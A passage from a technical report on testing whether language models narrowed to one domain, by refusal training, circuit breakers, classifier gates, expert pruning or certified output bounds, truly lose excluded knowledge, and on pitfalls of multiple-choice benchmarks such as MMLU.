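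The held-out column covers only two categories, question answering and general requests. Some of the general requests may ask for a summary or a story, which the model that accepts writing tasks should not refuse, so 100% refusal isn't quite the right goal for that model.

### How varied the rejected examples need to be

Yunis and colleagues then varied the number of task categories that supplied rejected examples but held the total at 2,048 prompts. With four categories, for example, each supplied 512. This design separates the effect of variety from the effect of more data.

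With sentiment analysis as the target, circuit breakers did better than fine-tuning when the rejected examples came from few categories, but fine-tuning improved greatly as the number of categories grew. The gate did well throughout, though it sometimes rejected too many target prompts. With summarization or program execution as the target, circuit breakers again did well on held-out tasks when there were few categories. With more categories, they did worse and preference training improved.

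The abstract of the final version states the same conclusion, that simple fine-tuning gives the best results when varied irrelevant examples are available and circuit breakers "perform quite well" when they are not. The researchers suspect that circuit breakers work less well with varied examples because training has to push the internal vectors for many different kinds of prompt away from their original values at once. They also found circuit breakers hard to tune, and a small change in the number of training steps could change the results widely.

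Most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples, although preference training kept improving with more. A developer with 500 rejected history questions would therefore probably gain more from adding questions on law, cookery and football than from collecting another 500 on history.

Comparing each model's internal vectors before and after training suggests why fine-tuning depends so much on its examples. Fine-tuning and preference training changed the vectors mainly near the end of the prompt, whereas circuit breakers changed them throughout. Circuit breakers had a much weaker effect on held-out tasks than on rejected tasks, but still a larger effect than the other two methods had on held-out tasks.

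The same study also tested closely related domains. The researchers allowed a single task, such as summarizing news articles, and treated all other summarization as excluded. Every trained method could separate the allowed task from the excluded ones when its training included other kinds of summarization as examples to reject. Without those examples, circuit breakers, the combined method and the gate still did well, but fine-tuning and preference training did not.

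When the rejection examples in training came only from near domains, which methods worked best on unrelated tasks depended on the target domain. For the news summarizer, preference training performed well, while circuit breakers and the combined method performed very poorly. For sentiment analysis, circuit breakers, the combined method and the gate did best. Near domains are normally harder to reject than far ones, but a model that has only seen near rejections may not reject far prompts, so developers need examples from both.

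Scoping by subject may be harder than these results imply. A request to summarize an article and a request to evaluate a function differ in their instructions, layout and expected answers, so a model may have told them apart by form, without understanding their content. A developer who wants a biology model can't rely on that, because questions about biology and law in MMLU have the same form.

All of these figures describe ordinary use, since prompts written to evade a restriction make refusals less reliable for prompted and trained models alike.

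### Gates on near and far text

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, by Elias Shaheen and Avi Mendelson, compares near and far domains directly. Their gate, described earlier, is trained only on target-domain text, so every excluded domain is held out. After discarding sparse-autoencoder features that are common in all kinds of text, the gate uses only the ten most active features in each layer of a Gemma-2 model. It gives each text an anomaly score based on how unusual the transitions between these features are.

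They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen off-topic text gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen on-topic one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The gate scored between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on the dataset and model size, with a collection of newsgroup posts as the on-topic text and four unrelated datasets as the off-topic text.

A gate can have a high AUROC and still be unusable. On film reviews, the gate for the 2-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.92, but a threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the reviews would also reject 62% of the on-topic posts. For the 9-billion-parameter model, such a threshold would reject 34% of them. A developer has to choose one threshold, so the share of on-topic posts rejected at that threshold is more useful than the AUROC.

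For the near test, Shaheen and Mendelson split individual datasets by topic or purpose, so that the target and excluded texts had a similar style. One dataset contains news articles on the world, sports, business, and science and technology, and each topic was used as the target in turn. The gate scored 0.88 to 0.98 with the smaller model and 0.81 to 0.90 with the larger one.

The comparison method is a likelihood ratio, which checks whether a model fine-tuned on the target assigns a text a higher probability than the original model does. It was almost perfect on the far test, with scores above 0.99, but scored between 0.73 and 0.82 on the news topics. A developer who ran only the far test would have picked the likelihood ratio without seeing that it does worse on neighboring subjects.

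The sharpest drop came on CLINC150, a set of requests to an assistant. The target is 150 specific purposes, from banking queries to mechanical instructions, and the off-topic requests fall outside all of them. The gate scored 0.74 with the smaller model and 0.84 with the larger one. To catch 95% of the off-topic requests, the smaller model's gate would have to reject 83% of the on-topic ones.

The researchers attribute the drop to the features, which are coarser than the 150 purposes. Many different requests activate the same few features, so the gate has no stable pattern to learn. But the likelihood ratio scored 0.87 and 0.85 on the same dataset, so part of the drop comes from this gate rather than the task. For a biology model, such features may capture a target as broad as "biology" but not a narrow or patchy one such as "freshwater ecology, plus anything on lab safety".

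Some apparent errors came from the labels. When the target was business news, the technology articles that the gate accepted most confidently were mostly about earnings, such as a report on Intel's profits. When the target was technology, it accepted business articles about software launches and a wireless network upgrade. A person might well have accepted them too. A tester should read the accepted questions from near domains before counting them as leakage.

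### Pruning a large model by domain

Scoping should also generalize when a developer deletes parts of the network. The test here measures accuracy on questions, which is closer to knowledge than a refusal rate is. *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2025) pruned DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, to save memory.

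DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each piece of text. The researchers ran 25 questions from one domain and the model's own answers through the model, and scored each expert on how strongly it affected the internal vectors. They kept the 128 highest-scoring experts in each of these layers and deleted the rest.

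The table shows how the pruned models did in other domains. The tests are a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), programming problems (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), a finance exam (FinanceIQ) and operating system tasks (AgentBench-OS).

| Experts kept for | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Medicine | Finance | Operating system |
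|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (full model) | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 82.1 | 40.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 58.2 | 3.5 |
| Programming | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 53.0 | 16.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 57.5 | 4.2 |

The science model still scored 75.9 on medicine, about 30 points more than the models pruned for mathematics or programming. None of the three was pruned using medical examples, so the science model probably scored higher because medicine is close to science. If the goal had been a science-only model, the attempt would have failed in this nearby held-out domain.

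The science model kept about as much of the original score in far domains (84% in mathematics and 85% in programming) as in medicine (82%). Dong and colleagues suggest that pruning preserves a core of general reasoning experts that many domains share. They also found that the 16 most active experts per layer were largely different for mathematics, science and programming, while the top 128 overlapped more. Keeping half the experts therefore keeps many of the experts that the excluded domains use.

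The operating-system test was the only one that all three pruned models came close to failing, possibly because of its form rather than its subject. It requires the model to carry out a task through commands, which none of the 25-question samples for mathematics or science would have required. Other results show that this pruning is sensitive to form. When the researchers pruned using ordinary text about mathematics instead of questions with the model's answers, the mathematics score fell from 79.2 to 29.3. A low score in an excluded domain could likewise come from an unfamiliar type of question and disappear if the questions on that subject took another form.

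The researchers also tried the reverse, active scoping, by deleting only the experts that ranked in the top 128 for one domain and for neither of the other two. Removing the science experts lowered the science score from 70.9 to 59.1, while mathematics rose by about two points and programming fell by about two. The model still answered most of the science questions it could answer before. In this model, much of a domain's ability seems to come from experts that other domains also use.

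### A bound instead of a sample

Each of these tests samples off-topic prompts and relies on other prompts giving similar results. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* offers a mathematical guarantee that covers every possible prompt. Emde and colleagues' method, VALID, combines a capable general model, *L*, as the main model with a much smaller guide model, *G*, trained only on target-domain text.

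*L* drafts an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The system then compares the probability that *L* gave this answer with the probability that *G* gives it, without showing *G* the prompt. It releases the answer only if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

where *N* is the answer's length in tokens (words or parts of words) and *k* is a threshold that the developer chooses. If the draft fails this check, *L* tries again, up to *T* times in total, and after that the system abstains.

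The guarantee follows almost directly. An answer can pass only if *L* gave it a probability of at most 2^(*kN*) times *G*(*y*), so the chance of releasing that answer on any one try is no higher than this. With *T* tries, the chance is at most *T* times as large. Writing *M* for the whole system,

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side. The bound therefore holds for any prompt, including one that nobody has thought of yet.

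For example, suppose *L* gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.1, while *G* gives 0.05 to each token of an on-topic answer and 0.01 to each token of an off-topic one. The ratio per token is then 2 for the on-topic answer and 10 for the off-topic one. If *k* is 2, the system allows a ratio of up to 4, so it releases the on-topic answer and blocks the off-topic one. A different prompt might make *L* less likely to give the off-topic answer, which could then pass the check. But for a ten-token answer and a single try, the chance of its release is still at most (4 × 0.01)^10, or about 1 in 100 trillion.

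This bound applies to a single answer. A domain certificate is the largest such bound among all the answers that the developer wants to forbid. Nobody can list all of these, so Emde and colleagues take the largest bound in a finite collection of off-topic answers. Their certificate holds for every prompt, but only for the answers in the collection. It therefore still depends on which off-topic answers were sampled, and a domain missing from the collection is held out much as a domain missing from a test would be.

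For an answer outside the collection, the bound is tight only if *G* assigns that answer a low probability. This is likely for an answer about contract law when *G* was trained only on medical text. It is less certain for an answer about nutrition or veterinary care.

The certificate also bounds the probability of each answer separately, and an off-topic answer can be worded in many ways. If each of a billion wordings has a bound of one in a billion, the bounds add up to one, which doesn't restrict the total. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot calculate the total over all forbidden answers. A developer who reads the certificate as the chance of any off-topic answer would be far too confident.

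The method also rejects some good answers. In the medical experiment, *L* was Llama-3-8B, the target was the biomedical question set PubMedQA, and the off-topic collection came from general reading-comprehension questions. Without restrictions, *L* scored 73.4% on PubMedQA. With a certificate of 1 in 100,000, the certified score was 66.7%, and with 1 in 10 billion it was 47.7%.

### A better guide that needs rejected examples

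A guide trained from scratch on one domain handles language poorly. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead start from Llama-3.2-1B, a small pretrained model. Because a pretrained model already rates off-topic text as plausible, they fine-tune it on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 off-topic ones. The most successful version turns the guide into a classifier that scores each answer on whether it belongs to the domain.

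On the certified PubMedQA test, this classifier version scored 72.4% with a certificate of either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 billion, almost the same as the unrestricted model's 72.5%. VALID scored 31.8% and 0.4% respectively, far lower than the scores Emde and colleagues reported for it. A difference in the off-topic collections might explain this, since the worst answer in the collection determines the certificate, and a more varied collection tends to contain a worse one. If so, the certificate depends heavily on the choice of sample, even though it looks like a guarantee.

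Unlike the original guide, the new guide learns from rejected examples, so it has to generalize beyond them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two collections of real conversations that they had not used in training, after removing the medical conversations. The classifier version reached an AUROC of 0.999 on one collection and 0.998 on the other. VALID, which was trained without off-topic examples, reached 0.970 and 0.993.

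These collections come from new sources but probably don't cover new domains. The off-topic training examples included thousands of real conversations with ChatGPT, and people ask chatbots about similar things wherever the conversations are collected. To test held-out domains, the researchers would have needed to remove a subject such as law or cooking from the training conversations and then test on it. The two collections also don't specifically test domains close to medicine, because everyday conversations are mostly far from it.

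### What a bound on outputs leaves open

Both versions check an answer without access to the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that may say "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. The same answer would pass the check if the question were how often to shower. The researchers suggest training *L* to repeat the subject in its answer, so that the guide can check it.

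This matters a great deal for multiple-choice tests, where the answer can be a single letter. "B" is equally acceptable as an answer in biology and in law, so the guide can't distinguish between them. The evaluation of VALID on PubMedQA scored each question on whether *L* chose the right option and, separately, on whether the guide would accept the correct answer written out in full. A tester running MMLU on a system like this would need full-sentence answers for the law and history questions too.

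The bound also leaves the knowledge in *L* intact, as any output filter does, and anyone with access to the weights of *L* can run it without the guide.

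## What a broad multiple-choice test measures

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends on a model's knowledge and supporting skills, the scoring method, luck, and any clues in the options that give the answer away. A change in accuracy after scoping could come from any of these.

In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated recall from reasoning on science questions. They extracted facts from one model's reasoning and added them to another model's prompt. With these facts, ordinary models could beat versions with extra training in step-by-step reasoning by 10% or more, so failure to recall the right fact had been limiting their performance. A tester can use the same method on a scoped model. If the model fails a question on contract law but answers it once the prompt states the relevant rule, its reading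 and reasoning still work.

### Scoring by letter and scoring by text

In MMLU's standard procedure, the tester compares the probabilities of the letters A to D and never sees what the model would have written. The tester can instead let the model write a reply and read its choice from the text. The two methods can give very different results for a model that declines questions.

Suppose a biology model would reply "I cannot answer that" to a question about contract law. Before it writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. "I" might get 97%, "B" 2%, and the other three answer letters 0.2% each. The letter method compares only the four letters, so it records the answer as B. If B is correct, the model gets full marks for a question it would have declined.

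Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *My Answer is C* that Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject because of its safety training. It therefore failed the subject completely when they scored the text it wrote, but did much better when they scored the probabilities it gave to the answer letters.

They also compared the two methods on MMLU as a whole, with a prompt that told each model to give only a single letter:

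| Model | Questions on which letter and text disagree | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7b | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama2 13b | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama2 70b | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7b v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7b v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The letter method gave all six models a lower score, so it isn't a clean measure of knowledge either. A model that is about to write "Sure, the answer is B" hasn't chosen a letter when the method checks for one. These models are old, and the two methods gave different answers less often for the larger ones. But a developer who has just trained a small model to open its replies with a refusal should expect the methods to differ a lot.

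Letter scores also depend on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues showed Llama2 70b a format example that ended in "Answer: C", its letter probabilities favored C on about 85% of a set of opinion questions, while its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers are more robust to changes in the prompt. The tester should therefore give the original and the scoped model the same solved examples.

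Reporting both scores makes sense for scoping. The text score shows what a user would get, and the letter score gives a rough idea of what the model could still do if it didn't refuse.

Text scoring needs a rule for refusals. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, counts a declined question as wrong but also reports how often each model declined. Without the refusal rate, two very different models can get the same score. On 100 law questions, one model might guess every answer and get 25 right, while another declines 70 and gets 25 of the remaining 30 right. Both score 25%, but the second model clearly knows some law and is inconsistent about refusing law questions.

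The choice of scoring scheme matters most for weak models. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied eight schemes to MMLU. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.89 and 0.96 under all of them, while the much weaker Command R7B ranged from 0.08 to 0.66. A scoped model is supposed to be weak in its excluded domains, so its scores there can be compared with the original model's only if both are scored under the same scheme.

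### Options that give the answer away

A model can often score above chance without any knowledge of the subject. The correct option may be longer or more carefully worded than the others, or may be the odd one out.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how often a model can find the correct answer from the options alone. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it the same way on questions outside its training set. It scored 39% on MMLU. On two harder benchmarks with ten options, where guessing gets 10%, it scored 41% (MMLU-Pro) and 34% (SuperGPQA).

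More options therefore don't guarantee a lower floor. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by a language model are easier to tell apart from the correct one. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, more than twice the chance level.

The biology questions in WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, have the same weakness. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of them right. Three language models given the options without the questions scored 55%, 51% and 50%.

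All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had guessed independently, all three would have been right on about 20 (one in 64). O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set. The table shows how their own models did on each part. The two filtered models learned from text that left out most material on dangerous biology.

| Model | All questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
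|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The strongly filtered model scored 39.9%, compared with a chance level of 25%. Some of that margin comes from questions that a model can answer without reading them, so the margin alone doesn't show that the model still knows a fair amount about the subject.

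Even the robust set has a floor above 25%. The overall scores of the three guessing models imply that they were right on 27% to 34% of the 868 questions that remained. The filtered models' 34% to 35% is therefore hardly better than the best score from the options alone. (The comparison is imperfect, since the guessing models were much larger than the filtered ones and may be better at spotting clues. The 405 questions were also the ones that these particular guessers got right, so a different guesser might do better on the rest.)

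### When a guess uses knowledge

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question isn't always cheating. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU. All 12 scored well above chance. The researchers then read the reasoning some of the models wrote before answering.

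Some of the reasoning was shallow. One question asked which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, picking the odd one out no longer worked.

More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model inferred a question on MMLU, its guess matched the real question in 77% of the cases it answered correctly and 13% of those it answered incorrectly. The written reasoning passed several checks but may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer. Longer reasoning barely improved the scores.

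A model that can reconstruct a law question from its options knows some law, so its success counts as leakage. Success from picking the longest option should not count as leakage because it takes no legal knowledge.

### Measuring the floor

The right floor is therefore the score a model can reach on these questions without knowing the subject. It is 25% only if the answer options contain no clues to the correct one. If a model falls from 65% to 39%, the retained-ability formula gives 0.35 with a floor of 25% and zero with a floor of 39%.

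There are several ways to measure the floor, and each has a flaw:

- A simple rule, such as choosing the longest option, uses no knowledge of the subject. But it picks up only one kind of clue, so the true floor may be higher.
- A small model trained on the options alone, like the one in Chandak and colleagues, finds many more clues. A scoped model that has never had this training probably can't use them all, so this floor may be too high.
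- The scoped model itself can answer with the questions removed. This shows what it actually gets from the options, but it may include knowledge of the subject that survived scoping.

The third method is the most useful because it allows a direct comparison. If the scoped model scores 33% in law both with and without the questions, reading them doesn't help it. If it scores 45% with them and 33% without, it is using the questions, and the leakage needs explaining. Running the longest-option rule as well takes almost no extra work. Both measurements have to be made separately for each subject, since the clues in law questions may differ from those in chemistry.

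### Testing without options

A tester can also leave the options out of the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues did this with a cloze test, in which the prompt contains only the question and the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length. The answer with the highest adjusted probability counts as the model's choice. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "All of the above" as an answer.

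The cloze test prevents the model from comparing options, but it may not reflect what the model would write. Chandak and colleagues checked several methods on mathematics problems against a program that grades written answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the cloze test scored 0.07 and ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26.

Answer matching, the preferred method, scored 0.97 or higher. In this method, the model answers the question in its own words, and a second model judges whether that answer means the same thing as the correct one. The second model can be small because this is its only task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores fell by over 20% when the models had to write answers without options. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, partly because models wrote shorter replies when they had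 no options to discuss.

Answer matching suits the target domain better than the excluded ones. Many multiple-choice questions have several acceptable answers when the options are removed. After Chandak and colleagues filtered out these questions, fewer than half remained, and a larger share of them were in science and mathematics than before. Someone testing a biology model would lose many of the law and history questions needed to measure leakage. Writing new questions with one short, definite answer would solve this, but it takes work.

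### Wrong answer keys

MMLU also contains mistakes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have an error, such as a wrong answer key, an unclear question or more than one correct option.

The errors are concentrated in certain subjects, including some that matter a great deal for a biology model. In virology, 57% of the questions had an error, and in 33% the key was wrong. For example, one key gave sending the American army to West Africa as the correct way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. More than 20% of the college chemistry questions also had errors.

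Wrong answer keys make forgetting look smaller than it is. Leaving other kinds of error aside, a model that knew all the virology would miss the 33 wrongly keyed questions in the sample and score 67%. A model that guessed would still score about 25%, because it would get about eight of those 33 questions right. A model that went from knowing everything to knowing nothing would therefore fall by 42 points instead of 75.

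Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on the published virology questions and 91% on the ones without errors. Virology is part of a biology model's target domain, so a tester who used the published questions could mistake wrong answer keys for a weak baseline. MMLU-Redux, the checked set from this study, marks the errors so that testers can leave those questions out, but only 43 of the 100 virology questions remain.

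The professional law questions are based on US law but don't specify it, so a model could lose marks for an answer that is correct under another country's law.

### Memorized questions

In professional law and formal logic, some models did as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. A model that reasons correctly should not match a wrong answer key, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had been trained on these questions and their answers. This problem, called contamination, is hard to avoid with questions that have been on the internet for years.

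*MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a replacement for MMLU designed to reduce contamination. The researchers collected 20,000 four-option questions in 14 fields from a wide range of websites, then rewrote them. They made half of the questions public and keep the other half private, running models on it at the developers' request.

GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the private half of MMLU-CF. It would be easy to blame contamination for the whole gap of 14.6 points, but their other results suggest that it explains only a small part. They applied three changes to both sets of questions, one after another:

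| Changes so far | GPT-4o on MMLU | GPT-4o on MMLU-CF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 79.8% |
| Rephrase the question | 86.1% | 78.6% |
| Also shuffle the options | 85.0% | 77.9% |
| Also replace some options with "None of the other choices" | 79.8% | 73.4% |

The last change makes the questions harder, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't isolate the effect of memorization. The first two changes lowered the MMLU score by 3.0 points and the MMLU-CF score by 1.9. The extra loss on MMLU, which is the best sign of contamination here, is only 1.1 points. That figure could underestimate contamination because the MMLU-CF questions also came from public websites. Most of the gap between the two scores existed before any rewriting, probably because the researchers chose harder questions for MMLU-CF.

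They also gave 40 models the MMLU questions without the answer options and checked whether the models could reproduce the options word for word. About one model in ten reproduced 1% to 5% of the options, and the rest reproduced less than 1%.

Contamination could still mislead a tester who is scoping a model. If the original model memorized some law questions and scoping disrupts its memory of their exact wording, its score will fall even though its knowledge of law is intact. The developer may also have used MMLU questions as rejected examples, in which case the model may decline those questions but still answer reworded versions. Rephrasing the questions and shuffling their options for both the original and the scoped model would help reveal either problem.

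### Overlapping subjects and misleading averages

MMLU's subject names don't cleanly separate kinds of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues needed a set of questions without biology, so they removed virology, medical genetics, and high school and college biology. The remaining 53 subjects still include anatomy, nutrition and clinical knowledge. This suited their purpose, because they wanted to remove only dangerous biology. But a tester who reused the set to look for leakage from a biology-only model would find plenty, and much of it would be biology knowledge that the model is supposed to have.

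Besides making successful scoping look like failure, an overall average hides which subjects survived. Suppose a model originally scored 80% in everything. After scoping, it still scores 80% on the tenth of the questions that belong to its target domain, and it guesses on the rest. Its total is

$$0.10 \times 80\% + 0.90 \times 25\% = 30.5\%$$

This is what the developer wanted, but a model that kept law and lost biology could get the same total if law also made up a tenth of the questions. So could a useless model that scores 30.5% in every subject. A higher floor also raises the total. If a model can score 39% in the excluded subjects from the answer options alone, the successful model's total rises to 43.1% without any leakage.

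### Choosing a benchmark

The table compares MMLU with four alternatives. The number of questions for MMLU-Pro comes from *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the number for GPQA Diamond from *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), and the number for SuperGPQA from Stanford AIMS Lab.

| Benchmark | Questions | Options | Subject labels | Level | Scores of strong models |
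|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,908 | 4 | 57 subjects | School to professional exams | 87.5–94.4% |
| MMLU-CF | 20,000 | 4 | 14 fields | Somewhat harder than MMLU | 80.3% (OpenAI o1) |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 10 | 14 fields | Harder, with more reasoning | 84.5–93.8% |
| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | 10 | 285 disciplines | Graduate | 61.8% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4 | Biology, chemistry, physics | Graduate | 75.8–92.4% |

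The three ranges come from *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) and cover six frontier models for MMLU and MMLU-Pro and three for GPQA Diamond. The scores for MMLU-CF and SuperGPQA are from models released by early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how the best models perform now. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that the frontier developers it reviewed no longer report MMLU scores. It lists 91.6% on MMLU-Pro for Claude Opus 5 and 94.1% on GPQA Diamond for GPT-5.6 Sol.

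The best models have therefore almost reached the maximum score on three of these benchmarks. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so many of the remaining "mistakes" on MMLU may be faults in the test.

Such high scores can hide damage in the target domain. A model could lose its more advanced biology knowledge and still answer nearly all the college biology questions correctly. High scores can also hide partial forgetting in the excluded domains, where a model might lose the finer points of contract law and still pass an undergraduate exam. Complete forgetting is easy to see because the score would fall from 92% to chance.

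Many scoping experiments use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which may score so close to chance on graduate-level questions that scoping can barely lower their scores. Llama-3.1-8B scores 68.1% on MMLU and 57.1% on MMLU-CF, so its score on either benchmark has room to rise or fall. Testers should choose a benchmark based on the original model's score in each subject, and they may need one for the target domain and another for the excluded domains.

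A benchmark's subject labels matter as much as its difficulty. GPQA Diamond can show damage to advanced biology, and perhaps leakage in physics and chemistry, but it has no law or history questions. Its 198 questions are split across three sciences, so its biology score also depends on rather few of them. MMLU-Pro covers more subjects, but its 14 fields are too broad to separate near domains from far ones. SuperGPQA's 285 disciplines make it easier to hold out a whole group of related subjects, and include fields that the other benchmarks mostly miss. MMLU is still a reasonable default for a small model because it has specific subject labels and a corrected subset.

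### Abilities that exams leave out

All five benchmarks consist of short questions with known answers. People also use language models to write documents, fix software, search for information and carry out multi-step tasks. A model can fail the questions on a subject and still do some of this work. For instance, a biology model that gets every question about property law wrong might still draft a usable tenancy agreement, because such agreements follow a standard pattern.

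The version of DeepSeek-R1 that Dong and colleagues pruned for mathematics kept far more of its ability on science questions than on operating system tasks, so an exam would have been a poor guide to how well it could use a computer. In their work on scientific problem-solving, Li and colleagues also found that some tests with free-form answers correlate only weakly with multiple-choice tests like GPQA, even within science.

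A closed-book test also doesn't measure what a model can do with tools. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions on dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Similarly, a biology model that fails every law question in a closed-book exam could look up contract law with a search engine and explain it. If users will have access to search, the tester should repeat some of the excluded questions with search switched on.

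Answer matching doesn't work for code or longer writing because there are many good ways to write a program or summarize a report. Chandak and colleagues suggest running the code, and using a language model with a detailed marking guide to score other tasks that have no single correct answer. To test whether a biology model can still write software, a developer has to ask it for a program and run the result.

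## How to read a flat, a chance-level and a below-chance score

Narrowing a model to one domain can leave its score in an excluded domain unchanged, lower it to chance, or lower it below chance. Each result has several possible causes, some unrelated to what the model knows. In an experiment by Delcourt and colleagues that kept the STEM subjects of MMLU and excluded the rest, one method barely changed the humanities score and another cut it to 0.6%, far below chance.

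### The Llama 3.2 experiment

The researchers used two small models from Meta, the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 Instruct. A refusal, recorded as the extra letter E, always counts as a wrong answer.

| Model | Version | STEM (target) | Humanities | Social sciences | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Original | 50.7% | 67.0% | 59.4% | 65.9% |
| 3B | Fine-tuned | 50.3% | 65.8% | 57.3% | 65.0% |
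| 3B | Gate | 43.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| 3B | Refusal prompt | 47.6% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| 3B | Two-step prompt | 48.6% | 54.5% | 65.3% | 66.5% |
| 1B | Original | 38.2% | 51.0% | 44.1% | 52.3% |
| 1B | Fine-tuned | 37.0% | 45.1% | 38.5% | 45.3% |
| 1B | Gate | 20.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 1B | Refusal prompt | 40.0% | 44.6% | 51.0% | 53.0% |
| 1B | Two-step prompt | 27.0% | 36.1% | 38.2% | 35.0% |

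Delcourt and colleagues set a random 10% of the model's weights to zero and then fine-tuned it on MMLU. They penalized activity in one block of the network whenever the text came from outside STEM, so that the block would be active only on STEM questions.

The larger model's scores hardly changed. By the retained-ability formula, it kept 94% to 98% of its advantage over guessing in the three excluded groups. This isn't very surprising, because the penalty doesn't directly discourage correct answers about history. It only reduces the activity of one block, and other blocks may be able to perform the same function.

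The smaller model kept 91% of its advantage in STEM and 71% to 77% in the excluded groups, so fine-tuning had some selective effect. But the deleted weights may have caused part of the loss. Repeating the procedure without the penalty would show how much.

The gate is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. It uses the model's internal vectors to predict whether the question is about STEM. The researchers trained classifiers on every fifth layer and kept the most accurate one. If the gate predicts STEM, the unchanged model answers. Otherwise, the system refuses.

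The humanities score is therefore 0.6% because the gate rejects the questions. The model behind the gate still has all the knowledge it used to score 67.0%.

### Working out how much the gate rejects

A tester can estimate the rejection rate from these scores. If the gate pays no attention to how difficult a question is, the accepted questions are as easy as the rest, and the original model gets the usual share of them right. Then

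$$\text{share accepted} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the gate}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

For the 3B model in STEM, this ratio is 0.435 / 0.507, or about 0.86, so the gate rejected about 14% of the questions it should have accepted. For the 1B model, it is 0.201 / 0.382, or about 0.53, so the gate rejected about 47%. A developer would probably not release a STEM assistant that rejects nearly half of STEM questions.

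The 3B model's gate accepted about 1% of the humanities questions. It accepted about 6.5% of the questions in the "other" group, perhaps because that group includes subjects that resemble STEM, such as virology and nutrition.

The retained-ability formula doesn't suit a gate, so the simple ratio is the better measure here. The formula gives 0.72 for the 3B model in STEM and −0.58 in the humanities because it assumes that a model without the knowledge would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly, but a question the gate rejects scores zero.

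But the ratio depends on the assumption about difficulty, which may not hold. The gate could be more likely to reject a plainly worded biology question than a calculus problem, even if the biology question is easier for the model. Without the assumption, the scores only set limits on the share of questions the gate rejected. The 3B model lost 7.2 percentage points in STEM, so the gate rejected at least 7.2% of the questions. If it also rejected every question the model would have gotten wrong, the share would be 56.5%. For the 1B model, the limits are 18% and 80%. A tester can avoid this arithmetic by counting the rejections directly.

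The 1B model probably scored 20.1% on STEM by answering about half of the questions with its usual accuracy. Someone who saw only the score could easily mistake it for guessing, because picking at random among five letters, one of which is always wrong, gives 20%.

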